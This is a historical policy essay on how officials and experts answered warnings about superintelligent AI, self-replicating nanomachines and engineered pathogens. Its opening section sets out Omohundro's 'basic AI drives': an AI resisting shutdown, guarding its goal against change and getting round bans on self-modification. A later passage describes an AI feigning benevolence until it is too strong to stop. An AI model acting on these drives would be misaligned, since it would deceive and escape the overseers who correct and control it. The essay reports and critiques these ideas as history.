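Yudkowsky warned against saying what "AIs" in general will want. Omohundro (2008) tried to do something close to that in *The Basic AI Drives*, by looking for behaviour that would be useful to a machine whatever its goal. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless the designers counteract it. He presented the paper in March 2008 at a conference in Memphis on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle any kind of task. In the transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

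1. An intelligent system, by definition, takes the actions that are most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Better software would improve every game the robot plays from then on, so changing its own software is one of the most valuable things it can do.
3. A careless change might alter the goal, and then all its later actions would be wasted by its present standards. It will therefore study itself closely first and set down its goal in an explicit form.
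4. It will also remove inconsistencies among its preferences, because these waste resources.
5. It will protect the goal from interference, since a robot with some other goal would play less chess.
6. A robot that somebody has switched off plays no chess at all, so it will try to prevent that.
7. More space, time, energy and matter help with nearly any goal. The robot will try to acquire them, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts.

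The fourth step rests on a theorem from economics. Suppose you would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. You will pay a little for each move, and after three moves you are back where you started, with less money. The only way to be safe from every such trap is to act as though you had given each outcome a numerical value and were maximising the average value you expect. Evolution and markets remove only the weaknesses that rivals are exploiting, but a machine able to inspect its own code could look for all of them in advance.

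Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. For example, a machine might add revenge to its goals and let its opponents know, because a credible threat deters attack. He did not think that designers could prevent self-improvement just by forbidding it. A machine barred from changing its own code might build another machine to do the forbidden calculations, and he expected it to treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

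The argument is weakest at its first step. The theorem shows how to avoid being exploited, but it does not show that a program good at chess will have any goal outside the chessboard. Deep Blue, for example, had no representation of its own off switch. Omohundro's conclusion applies to machines that reason about the whole world, including themselves, and he claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful system would become such a machine. Mark Waser argued the opposite in the same year, saying that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. Ten years later, Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, tested the theory against four objections, including the possibility that there are objective moral truths and the fact that human motives are much messier than a single goal. He found the theory open to criticism but not refuted.

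### What they asked of governments

None of the three asked for a law. Good wanted somebody to build the machine soon, and Omohundro wanted designers to be careful and to include human values. Yudkowsky considered politics, and sorted the possible remedies by how many people would have to cooperate. He thought it far easier to raise $100 million for research than to change politics worldwide. In his view, legislation might require researchers to publish their safety plans, or punish those whose AIs caused damage. This could be enough if the world can survive a few bad AIs, but not if the first powerful AI determines everything that follows. He called the benefit of limiting supercomputer use dubious and expected every AI researcher to fight such limits. He would not have campaigned for them or put much effort into opposing them.

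Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) restated the case on behalf of the Singularity Institute in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was too strong to stop, but accepted that improvements might get harder to find as the easy ones ran out. Joy had wanted to restrict such technologies. Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected a restrictive treaty to be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give whoever had it. They proposed research on forecasting and on machines that keep stable goals while rewriting themselves. Their proposal closest to a job for governments was research on international cooperation to avoid an arms race in which the least careful competitor wins.

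Congress had already included a clause about AI in the 2003 nanotechnology law, and Sherman was giving speeches about superhuman intelligence. A legislator who read all this literature would have found research to fund but hardly anything to regulate.

### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened its Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The terms of reference, on AAAI's website, covered the possible loss of human control over intelligent machines. They mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and the "singularity" of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who expected superhuman machines to change the world in ways no one could predict. The panel was also to consider research guidelines and policies to constrain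 what autonomous systems do.

Its 25 members, counting the chairs, were among the best-known people in the field. They included Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built a driverless car that won a Pentagon-sponsored desert race in 2005. Neither Yudkowsky nor Omohundro was a member.

After some months of email and telephone calls, 19 of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA in 1975. In the interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is a fabulous place for a reflective meeting. They also had the symbolism in mind, but did not want anyone to make too much of it. The biologists had faced a sudden new power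 to alter genes, whereas AI was advancing steadily, and its own researchers often found the pace disappointing.

The panel worked in three subgroups:

| Subgroup | Chair | What its members discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns, control | David McAllester | The intelligence explosion, the singularity, large-scale loss of control |
| Shorter-term challenges | Milind Tambe | Privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, handing control between machine and user, criminal or hostile uses of AI |
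| Ethical and legal issues | David Waltz | Liability for decisions by machines, for instance in medicine or the targeting of weapons; machines that imitate feelings |

Horvitz and Selman reported overall scepticism about the fears that Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro had raised, including an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. McAllester's subgroup suggested outreach to people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", and wanted to turn attention back to problems that researchers could already work on.

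Members saw value in more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted research to better define "intelligence explosion" and the different forms one might take, so that researchers could judge how likely each was. This fits badly with the panel's proposal to tell the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, because some members thought that nobody had yet defined it properly.

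The interim report contains no reply to the individual steps of the argument. It also gives no probability, whereas the Oxford survey produced numbers that others could dispute. Horvitz and Selman did not mention Yudkowsky or Omohundro, and described the fear mostly through novels, films and Ray Kurzweil's optimistic books.

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists press coverage that includes a New York Times article of 25 July 2009, the month before the interim report, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The panel wanted to give the public nearly the opposite message.

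### Why the panel was not worried

The subgroup behind the reassurance, chaired by McAllester, had talked of sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". The interim report does not include that rationale. When somebody later emailed McAllester to ask about progress in sharing it, he answered that many people had supported the wording. His recorded answer did not mention any published reasons. He did not share the reassurance himself. He thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of "an AI chain reaction in the next few decades", the event the public was being reassured about, and he was trying his very hardest to make it happen.

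Horvitz, too, expressed mixed feelings. In a radio interview, he compared fearing that his virtual receptionist could lead to a machine that takes over the world to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But when asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said no.

A book on the singularity reprinted the interim report as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), which still said that the final report had not been issued. In a reply printed with it, the computer scientist Itamar Arel attributed the panel's attitude to disappointment that the great breakthrough had never come. He thought one might still come fairly soon and that dismissing the possibility could be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge was much less bothered. He liked what the panel had said about collaboration between people and machines, and thought nobody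 needed to be a lone voice on the singularity because more and more people would get involved in it anyway.

The best account of the panel's mood is in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides that its co-chair, Selman, prepared about five years later. He recalled a general feeling that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. He also recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". These are reasons to distrust the people giving the warnings, but they do not answer the argument itself. The objections were also only partly accurate. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were outsiders, but Omohundro was a computer scientist. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, had speculated that a machine set to prove a famous mathematical conjecture might use up the Earth to build more computers. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and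 Peter Norvig, had included a section on the risks since at least 2003.

Yudkowsky had explained in his chapter why AI researchers stayed silent. They had promised human-level machines for fifty years, failed in public, and learned not to talk about the subject. Anyone who worked on making a superhuman AI friendly also seemed to be claiming that their own program would soon need that work.

The panel had a fair defence. No program in 2009 could have begun to redesign itself, and Good's own forecast had already failed. The dangers Tambe's subgroup identified were real, including its warning that future computer viruses might learn about their victims over long periods before striking. Researchers who saw every day how badly their robots coped with an ordinary room had reason to think superintelligence was far off. But the panel offered to pass on a different claim, that superintelligence was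 unlikely.

The panel's view mattered because its members were the kind of experts governments would have consulted. With the Office of Technology Assessment gone, a committee or agency that wanted to know whether to take Yudkowsky seriously would have had to ask outside experts, and the obvious ones were on the panel or had been taught by someone who was. It would have heard the leaders of the profession disagree with a small charity. The interim report made no recommendation to any government, and an official who accepted its conclusion did not need one. Officials did defer to the profession in October 2016, when a White House report agreed with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

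### Armed robots

Officials were quicker to act on another warning about AI. In September 2009, a month after the interim report, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They wanted governments to agree on limits to military robots and to prohibit machines that decide for themselves whom to kill. They were worried about machines with little intelligence, not superintelligence. They feared that such machines would be unable to tell a soldier from a civilian, and that leaders who could fight without risking their own troops would go to war more readily.

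The US Defense Department issued a directive on autonomy in weapons on 21 November 2012. It required thorough testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials had to approve, before development and again before use, weapons that would select and attack human targets without further human action. Exceptions included supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks.

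The campaigners had wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, but the department only set conditions for them. The order of events does not prove that the campaigners caused the directive, because the department owned thousands of drones and had its own reasons to want a policy. Officials could write a rule about who must approve a weapon because armed drones already existed, a single department bought and commanded them, and the laws of war already covered the harm in question. Nobody could have written a comparable rule in 2012 for an intelligence explosion, in which a machine redesigns itself, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues had not suggested one.

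Selman thought that AI researchers could probably agree on a ban on autonomous lethal drones. He expected much more trouble with the underlying technology, because face recognition already existed and driverless cars need the same autonomy as a weapon.

### The change of opinion among researchers

In the same slides, Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years of the panel. The main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear. For decades, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that another system would describe the surroundings, but none could. He noted that even Thrun's car had driven "blind" in 2005. Researchers could now combine all those older techniques with working machine vision.

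Much of the improvement came from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. The main ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed more computing power than was then available. According to Selman, nobody had predicted the advance, and many researchers had already given up on neural networks. The leading experts of 2009 had therefore missed a change in their own field that was only a few years away, which is a reason to give less weight to what they said about the following decades.

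More researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but Selman found no consensus on what to do about it. The biologists of 1975 could physically contain their experiments and ban the worst of them, but he thought AI researchers would do better to build in safeguards, such as proofs that a system will stay within set limits or a separate program that monitors it. He gave this approach the heading "Friendly AI by design" and credited it to Russell. In January 2015, Horvitz and Selman signed an open letter that called for more research on keeping AI systems beneficial and under control. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much of the work behind deep learning.

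Hinton and Bengio also helped write a paper on an intelligence explosion in September 2026, as did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their standing does not make Good's argument correct, just as the AAAI panel's standing did not refute it, but nobody can still dismiss the idea as coming from outside the field. A government that consulted the profession's leaders in 2009 would have heard that they were comfortable, but it could not expect that answer from these four.

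## Self-replicating machines: the nanotechnology law of 2003 and the study it ordered

In December 2003, five years before AAAI convened its panel, President Bush signed a nanotechnology law in which Congress asked for advice on some of the same fears. The law required the National Research Council to study, among other things, self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI.

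### Assemblers and grey goo

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide. In a 1981 paper and his 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed using a nanoscale arm to hold a reactive molecule and press it against the right spot on a workpiece, so that a bond formed only there. Living cells already do something similar with ribosomes, molecular machines that follow genetic instructions to build proteins by joining amino acids one at a time. Drexler called his artificial version an assembler and thought it could build almost any stable arrangement of atoms.

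One assembler would take a very long time to make anything big enough to see, so Drexler wanted the first one to make copies of itself. He imagined a machine that could build a copy in 1,000 seconds. If each copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion machines after ten hours, or 36 doublings. With unlimited raw material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

The grey goo scenario rests on the same arithmetic. A replicator in a tank stops when its chemicals run out, but one that could live on sunlight and plant matter could feed on the whole living world. Drexler saw no reason to think that bacteria are the toughest possible replicators, just as birds are not the fastest possible fliers. He warned that an escaped machine might outcompete bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He still wanted people to develop assemblers, but carefully.

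Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist at Rice University, thought assemblers were impossible. He argued that controlling a reaction would mean holding all the atoms around it, and that the "fingers" needed to do this would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes control reactions without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, so they could not make many of the materials that industry uses. They still disagreed in their last exchange, published the week Bush signed the law.

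Robert Freitas, who supported Drexler's ideas, calculated in 2000 that if self-replicating machines did work, fast replication would release enough heat to make them detectable. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 degrees would need around 20 months to consume all life on Earth, which would allow some time for a response.

By 2004, Drexler no longer thought that an accident was the main danger. *Safe exponential manufacturing*, a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, described a nanofactory, a box of tiny machines fixed in place like those on an assembly line. The machines would need a supply of purified chemicals. A nanofactory could make the parts for a second one, so production could still grow exponentially, but its machines could not move about, feed on plants or evolve. Somebody could still build a free-living replicator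 on purpose, though it would be very difficult and bring little gain, and Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit it. They were more worried that countries would use nanofactories to make new weapons quickly and cheaply. Congress had passed its law before this paper appeared, so its members were working from the older view that an accident was the main danger.

### The hearing of April 2003

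The House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) records the committee's 9 April hearing on a bill to fund nanotechnology research. The briefing paper for members summarised Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's recent novel *Prey*, in which intelligent nanorobots breed and hunt people. The paper added that many experts thought Joy's predictions belonged in science fiction.

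Most of the members who spoke agreed with those experts. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman and one of the bill's two main sponsors, called grey goo "the most extravagant fear about nanotechnology" and said he did not share it. He worried that the debate itself could become muddled. The senior Democrat, Ralph Hall, also attributed some of the concerns to science fiction, but he took the possible health effects of nanoparticles seriously and did not want researchers simply to tell the public to trust them. Members of both parties recalled the public reaction against genetically modified food. Before any witness spoke, the committee's leaders already considered the health effects of nanoparticles worth studying, but not grey goo.

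Four witnesses testified. Kurzweil spoke first, followed by Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre at Rice that studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment. The other two were Langdon Winner, a political scientist, and Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute.

Kurzweil told the committee that a self-replicating machine could become a kind of non-biological cancer that threatened the planet. He expected the "golden age" of nanotechnology, and computers more powerful than the human brain, in the 2020s. He opposed Joy's proposal to give up nanotechnology because it was advancing on hundreds of fronts, so a government could stop it only by giving up nearly all technology, and because a ban would drive the work underground. He thought engineered viruses were the more immediate danger and wanted much more spending on antiviral drugs.

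Kurzweil cited the computer virus as evidence that people could cope with self-replicating machines. Experts had once feared that this artificial self-replicator would destroy the networks it infected, but an unregulated industry had reduced it to a nuisance. However, programmers learned to stop viruses by trial and error, after many had already done damage, and Bostrom said that approach would be useless against an existential risk. Kurzweil's partial answer was that people would respond far more strongly to something deadlier. That might be enough if the machines needed 20 months to do their work, but it would not help much if they needed only a few days.

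Peterson wanted the government to find out whether molecular manufacturing was possible. She argued that until somebody settled that question, nobody could run a sensible research programme on it or study its effects on society. She proposed that supporters and critics each present their technical case to a group of unbiased physicists. This was among the easiest of the requests described so far for a government to grant, because it required only a small panel and perhaps a year.

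### What Congress put into the law

The U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008. About $25 million of that, less than 1 per cent, was for the Environmental Protection Agency. Most of the Act deals with research centres, budgets and plans.

One clause requires the nanotechnology programme to ensure that officials consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns as the technology develops, including the use of nanotechnology "in enhancing human intelligence and in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The clause does not limit what anyone may build, but it requires the programme to fund research on such questions, make its research centres work on them, and hold public discussions, for instance through citizens' panels, an idea that Winner favoured.

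The Act does not say who proposed the words about AI. The committee's summary of the bill as introduced mentions societal and ethical concerns but not AI, which suggests that somebody added the AI wording after the April hearing. The most likely author is Brad Sherman, who sat on the Science Committee, attended the hearing, and campaigned for years about superhuman intelligence, which he called engineered intelligence.

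Congress also ordered two one-time studies from the National Research Council. The first should have been Peterson's review. The bill the House passed in May 2003 required the study to judge whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if so, how soon it might become commercial. The final Act required it to judge only whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for making materials and devices. Chemists already used self-assembly, in which molecules fall into place by themselves, as they do when water freezes. It is very different from using an arm to put each molecule where a designer wants it. Drexler's supporters blamed the change on lobbying by the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group.

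The second study was to assess the need for "standards, guidelines, or strategies" to make sure that nanotechnology developed responsibly. Congress listed six subjects for it, drawn almost entirely from the debate about Drexler's machines. Encryption, one of the six, belongs to that debate because the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines had recommended encrypting a replicator's instructions so that people could not freely copy the design.

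### What the study did with the six subjects

The National Research Council's committee answered both requests in one report, *A Matter of Size* (2006). The report reprints the six subjects in an appendix, but its chapter on responsible development does not discuss them one by one. The committee wrote that its analysis "focused on current EHS research" (environmental, health and safety) and that ethical and social concerns were not central to its deliberations.

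The committee had also held a workshop on responsible development in Washington in March 2005. One of its five sessions was on defensive technologies, human enhancement and ethics, so the workshop did address some of the topics on the list. The table covers the chapter, the workshop and a separate chapter on molecular self-assembly.

| Subject that Congress listed | What the committee did with it |
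|---|---|
| Self-replicating nanoscale machines | No assessment of the danger. The self-assembly chapter considers whether anyone could build molecular manufacturing systems |
| Release of such machines into nature | Nothing on machines, but a good deal on how people and wildlife might come into contact with nanoparticles |
| Encryption | Nothing |
| Defensive technologies | A workshop talk on the ethics of military nanotechnology |
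| Enhancement of human intelligence | A workshop talk on the ethics of human enhancement |
| Development of AI | Nothing beyond a remark that nanotechnology is converging with information technology and cognitive science |

Neither talk led to a recommendation. George Khushf, a philosopher, described plans for fast connections between brains and machines, and complained that people who examined each piece separately would miss the larger change in human abilities. Rosalyn Berne, an ethicist, spoke about weapons and soldiers' equipment but did not discuss protection against runaway replicators, which is what "defensive technologies" had meant in the debate about grey goo.

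Self-replicating machines came up at the workshop only when speakers reported what the public thought of them. Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication, had surveyed 706 Americans in 2004 and found that they worried most about losing their privacy and least about self-replicating robots. Another researcher found that people based their concerns mainly on experience, not on fears of nanorobots running out of control.

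The committee knew about the older debate. The workshop's reading list included Joy's essay, Crichton's novel and the paper by Phoenix and Drexler. At an earlier meeting, in February 2005, the committee had heard from Neil Jacobstein of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, an organisation close to Drexler. So it had a specific proposal to consider, a ban on free-living replicators, and could have said whether the United States needed such a ban.

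Most of the chapter is about nanoparticles. Two research teams had put carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, into the lungs of mice and rats, and both found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary soot-like particles. Publications on accidental and natural ultrafine particles outnumbered those on engineered nanomaterials by about 100 to 1, and the older results did not easily apply to the engineered materials. Colvin told the workshop that carbon-60, a ball of 60 carbon atoms that manufacturers hoped to use in fuel cells, was very toxic to cells in a dish, but that changing its surface made it almost harmless.

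Laboratories could investigate these dangers, and factories could reduce them. The government planned to spend $38.5 million on such research in 2006, a little under 4 per cent of its nanotechnology budget, while the campaign group Environmental Defense wanted at least $100 million a year. The National Research Council believed that nobody could yet rigorously assess the risk from engineered nanomaterials. The chapter's only recommendation was to expand research on their environmental, health and safety effects.

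### Whether anyone could build the machines

The committee went beyond what Congress had asked for in the other study. It quickly answered the official question, since manufacturers already used self-assembly to make membranes and medical sensors. It then considered a broader one, whether people could build manufacturing systems that assemble complex products with molecular precision. This was close to the question Congress had dropped from the bill.

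Self-assembly alone cannot reliably make complex products, because it has no way to correct errors. If each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going into the wrong place, a device with 1,000 parts will come out perfect about 90 per cent of the time, but one with 100,000 parts will do so only about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells reduce such errors by checking and sorting their components, and a factory for complex products would need to do something similar.

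The committee found encouraging experiments. One group had used a fine probe to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction on individual molecules. Another had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen points in a silicon crystal. Both experiments were slow and very difficult. If the smallest feature chip factories could make kept halving in size every five years, industry would reach the scale of single atoms in about 40 years, although the committee did not count on that.

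The committee had more trouble with Drexler's proposals because nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. His calculations used accepted science, but they described tools that nobody could yet make, and a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee compared this sort of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Rockets have since reached space but nobody has built a space elevator, so Drexler's supporters and critics could both cite the comparison.

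The National Research Council concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It thought the government should fund researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations connected to the long-term vision.

Drexler took this as support. In his account, the committee had examined the technical case without refuting it and had called for experiments, which the federal agencies then neglected to fund. He was right that the committee, unlike Smalley, had left open whether his machines were possible. But it had also placed his work outside the mainstream of science and engineering, and found that it did not yet amount to a research plan. In 2007, the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a research organisation that manages several national laboratories, published a roadmap that tried to supply such a plan.

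If nobody can predict what molecular manufacturing will be able to do, the weapons that worried Phoenix and Drexler can't be ruled out. The committee did not make that connection, and it wrote its chapter on responsible development as though its chapter on feasibility had given no cause for concern.

Superhuman machines came up again in Congress in March 2007, when the Joint Economic Committee, which studies the economy but cannot write laws, issued a staff paper called *Nanotechnology: The Future Is Coming Sooner Than You Think*. Joseph Kennedy, a committee economist, wrote it for Jim Saxton, the senior Republican. After describing several generations of nanotechnology, the paper discussed the singularity, which some observers expected after about 2020. It presented this as a forecast made by others, and the paper led to no law.

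### The British report

Britain had the same argument at almost the same time. In April 2003, newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. He later wrote that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. In June 2003, the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a study. Their working group, led by the engineer Ann Dowling, published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties* in July 2004.

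Its priorities resembled those of the American committee two years later. It wanted factories and laboratories to treat nanoparticles as hazardous, regulators to treat them as new substances, and everyone to avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known. But Dowling's group also answered the question about self-replicating machines. An annex on grey goo explained that scientists had no idea how to make such a machine, and the group advised regulators to concentrate on more immediate problems, a judgement that critics could see and dispute.

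The British government was slow to fund research even on the toxicity of nanoparticles, which officials agreed was a real, near and measurable danger. The working group had asked for a dedicated research programme. According to the National Research Council, ministers accepted in their 2005 reply that more research was necessary but set out no plans for it, and that December they published a paper identifying the gaps in knowledge. In 2007, the government's own Council for Science and Technology criticised the slow progress.

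### Was this a reasonable answer?

The American committee was probably right to spend most of its limited time on particles. Workers were already handling nanotubes, and the animal experiments gave a reason to protect them. Later evidence supported that concern. In 2014, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. Nobody was handling assemblers, and it is hard to write a safety standard for a machine when experts cannot agree whether it can exist. By 2004, Drexler himself was saying that useful nanofactories did not require dangerous replicators.

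That justifies the committee's priorities, but it should still have answered Congress, which had asked whether six named subjects needed standards, guidelines or strategies. "Not yet" would have been a good answer for most of them. The committee could have given it in two or three pages, with its reasons and some idea of what evidence should make officials look again, as the British working group did in an annex. It could also easily have said that a committee on nanotechnology was the wrong body to judge superhuman AI and that Congress should ask somebody else.

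The omission mattered most for AI. The report had a careful chapter on whether the technology underlying self-replicating machines was possible. Congress had also put the question of AI into law, and the Council had accepted the contract, but the report contained neither an assessment of AI nor a reason for leaving it out. Officials in 2006 still had no expert opinion on machines more intelligent than people, and the next substantial one was the AAAI panel's. The Council's answer might well have been just as dismissive, since most experts were at the time, but it would have given Congress public advice, with reasons that later committees could check against events.

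Congress shares the blame because it removed the question about molecular manufacturing from the bill but kept the questions about its dangers. The Council therefore had to advise on safeguards for a technology without being told to find out whether it was possible. The Act also treated AI as an effect of nanotechnology, so it sent questions about AI to experts in materials, electronics and toxicology.

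### Where the machines and the clause stand now

Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory. Researchers can place single atoms and fold DNA into designed shapes, and three chemists shared a Nobel prize in 2016 for molecular machines. None of this amounts to a general way of manufacturing things. The golden age of nanotechnology that Kurzweil predicted has not arrived by the time he expected. Drexler has written mostly about AI in recent years.

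The words about AI were still in the Act after amendments in December 2022. They may apply more widely than their author intended. Kurzweil told the House Committee on Science in 2003 that some definitions of nanotechnology cover anything with key features smaller than 100 nanometres, and that electronics already had features that small. By that standard, the chips that run today's AI systems are products of nanotechnology, and the programme must by law ensure that officials consider what those chips might lead to, though the clause gives it no power to inspect or stop anything. The order to study the six subjects also remains in the law, as a one-time task for the Council's first review, which the Council finished in 2006.

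## Engineered pathogens: the warnings that produced rules

Two months before President Bush signed the nanotechnology law, another committee of the National Research Council published advice on how to stop terrorists from exploiting biological research. Within five months, the government had announced the advisory board that the committee had recommended. By the end of 2010, federal officials had written guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA, and a presidential commission had reviewed synthetic biology as a whole. Officials did more about engineered pathogens than about any other new danger that Joy, Bostrom and Rees had described. But nearly all the measures they adopted in those years were voluntary, and officials worried about terrorism and laboratory accidents but seldom about extinction.

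### After the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Officials said the sender was most likely an American microbiologist who had obtained the strain from a culture collection. This raised doubts about the trustworthiness of scientists as well as the security of their laboratories, according to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* in Issues in Science and Technology.

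The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters had used a natural strain. Congress responded in 2002 by tightening the rules on "select agents", dangerous pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only if they register with the government. Those rules were binding, and later officials could build on the list of agents and the staff of inspectors.

Controls on dangerous pathogens worked by limiting who could obtain a sample. In July 2002, Eckard Wimmer and his colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without using any live virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey write in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) that the result did not surprise specialists but changed the policy debate. Wimmer told the New York Times that he meant it as a warning that terrorists could make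 weapons "without needing the real thing".

The National Research Council had meanwhile asked a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, to look at dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also be used to do harm. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), came out in draft in October 2003. It made seven recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*. Most relied on biologists to police themselves. Universities would teach researchers about misuse, and journals would decide whether to print a risky result. Fink's committee also named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as work that would make a vaccine ineffective. Local biosafety committees, which American universities had run since the recombinant DNA controversy of the 1970s, would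 do the first review and pass the hard cases to a national body.

The Bush administration liked this. The president's science adviser, John Marburger, said that scientists could have done nothing more reassuring to the public, according to the Arms Control Association's *National Academy of Sciences Releases Key Report on Biomedical Research*. On 4 March 2004, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In the announcement (HHS, 2004), the head of the National Institutes of Health compared the board to the committee that had advised on recombinant DNA for decades. The department did not appoint the board's 24 members until June 2005. *Advisory board tackles life sciences issues* reported that they first met the day after their appointment.

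The board could advise federal agencies but could not forbid an experiment. In 2007 it proposed a system for reviewing dual-use research, similar to the one Fink's committee had wanted. The government did not require such reviews until March 2012, after a public dispute over two bird flu experiments, and then only for certain research that it funded or carried out.

In July 2026, a much stricter policy replaced the earlier federal rules on dual-use research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that it bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful. Institutions that break it can lose their funding for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026)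 noted that most of the policy's seven categories of experiment had already appeared in the "excellent yet neglected" Fink report. Officials created the board quickly but took more than twenty years to turn the list of experiments into a prohibition, which still applies mainly to institutions that take federal money.

### Kofi Annan at the United Nations

In an April 2006 report on terrorism to member states, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called a biological attack the most important terrorist threat that governments were neglecting. He expected that tens of thousands of laboratories would soon be able to manipulate genes. He thought the controls would have to resemble the fight against computer crime more than the control of nuclear weapons. He proposed a forum where governments, companies, scientists and public health officials would work out safeguards together. He repeated the idea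 that November in a speech at St Gallen in Switzerland, where he spoke of accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

The General Assembly adopted a counter-terrorism strategy that September. In it, the Assembly noted the importance of Annan's proposal and invited the UN to build a database of biological incidents, but a resolution of this kind is not binding. Annan left office at the end of the year, and governments did not create a forum on the scale he had described.

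The existing treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, binds its members and prohibits the weapons, but it has no inspectors because the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001. Members met in Geneva in late 2006 and gave the convention a support office with three staff. Fink's advice had a far smaller audience than Annan's, but it went to a government that paid for much of the research and could act alone.

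### Orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of genes, genomes and organisms. Laboratories usually order pieces of DNA from companies, so a government that wants to stop dangerous orders can concentrate on the suppliers. At least one supplier, Blue Heron Biotech near Seattle, began checking orders against the list of select agents soon after the anthrax letters.

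Some of the people inventing the technology wanted every supplier to screen its orders. In 2004, the Harvard geneticist George Church circulated a proposal that would also have had the authorities license equipment and a central clearinghouse investigate suspicious requests. In December 2004, before anyone had worked out the details, Congress made unauthorised production of the smallpox virus a crime, with a sentence of 25 years to life. Epstein and his colleagues explain that the law defined the virus so loosely that it arguably also covered the harmless relative used in smallpox vaccine. Suppliers were afraid that filling an innocent order could make them accomplices to a serious crime. This binding but badly drafted rule gave them a reason to help write something better.

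A Guardian reporter provided another reason in June 2006, when he used an invented company name to buy a tiny fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. He had taken scientific advice to make sure the fragment was as harmless as possible, and it was far from being a virus. But the story showed that many suppliers did not check what they were selling or to whom. That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to agree on security practices and lobby for sensible regulation, and they worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious customers. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually stopped functioning.

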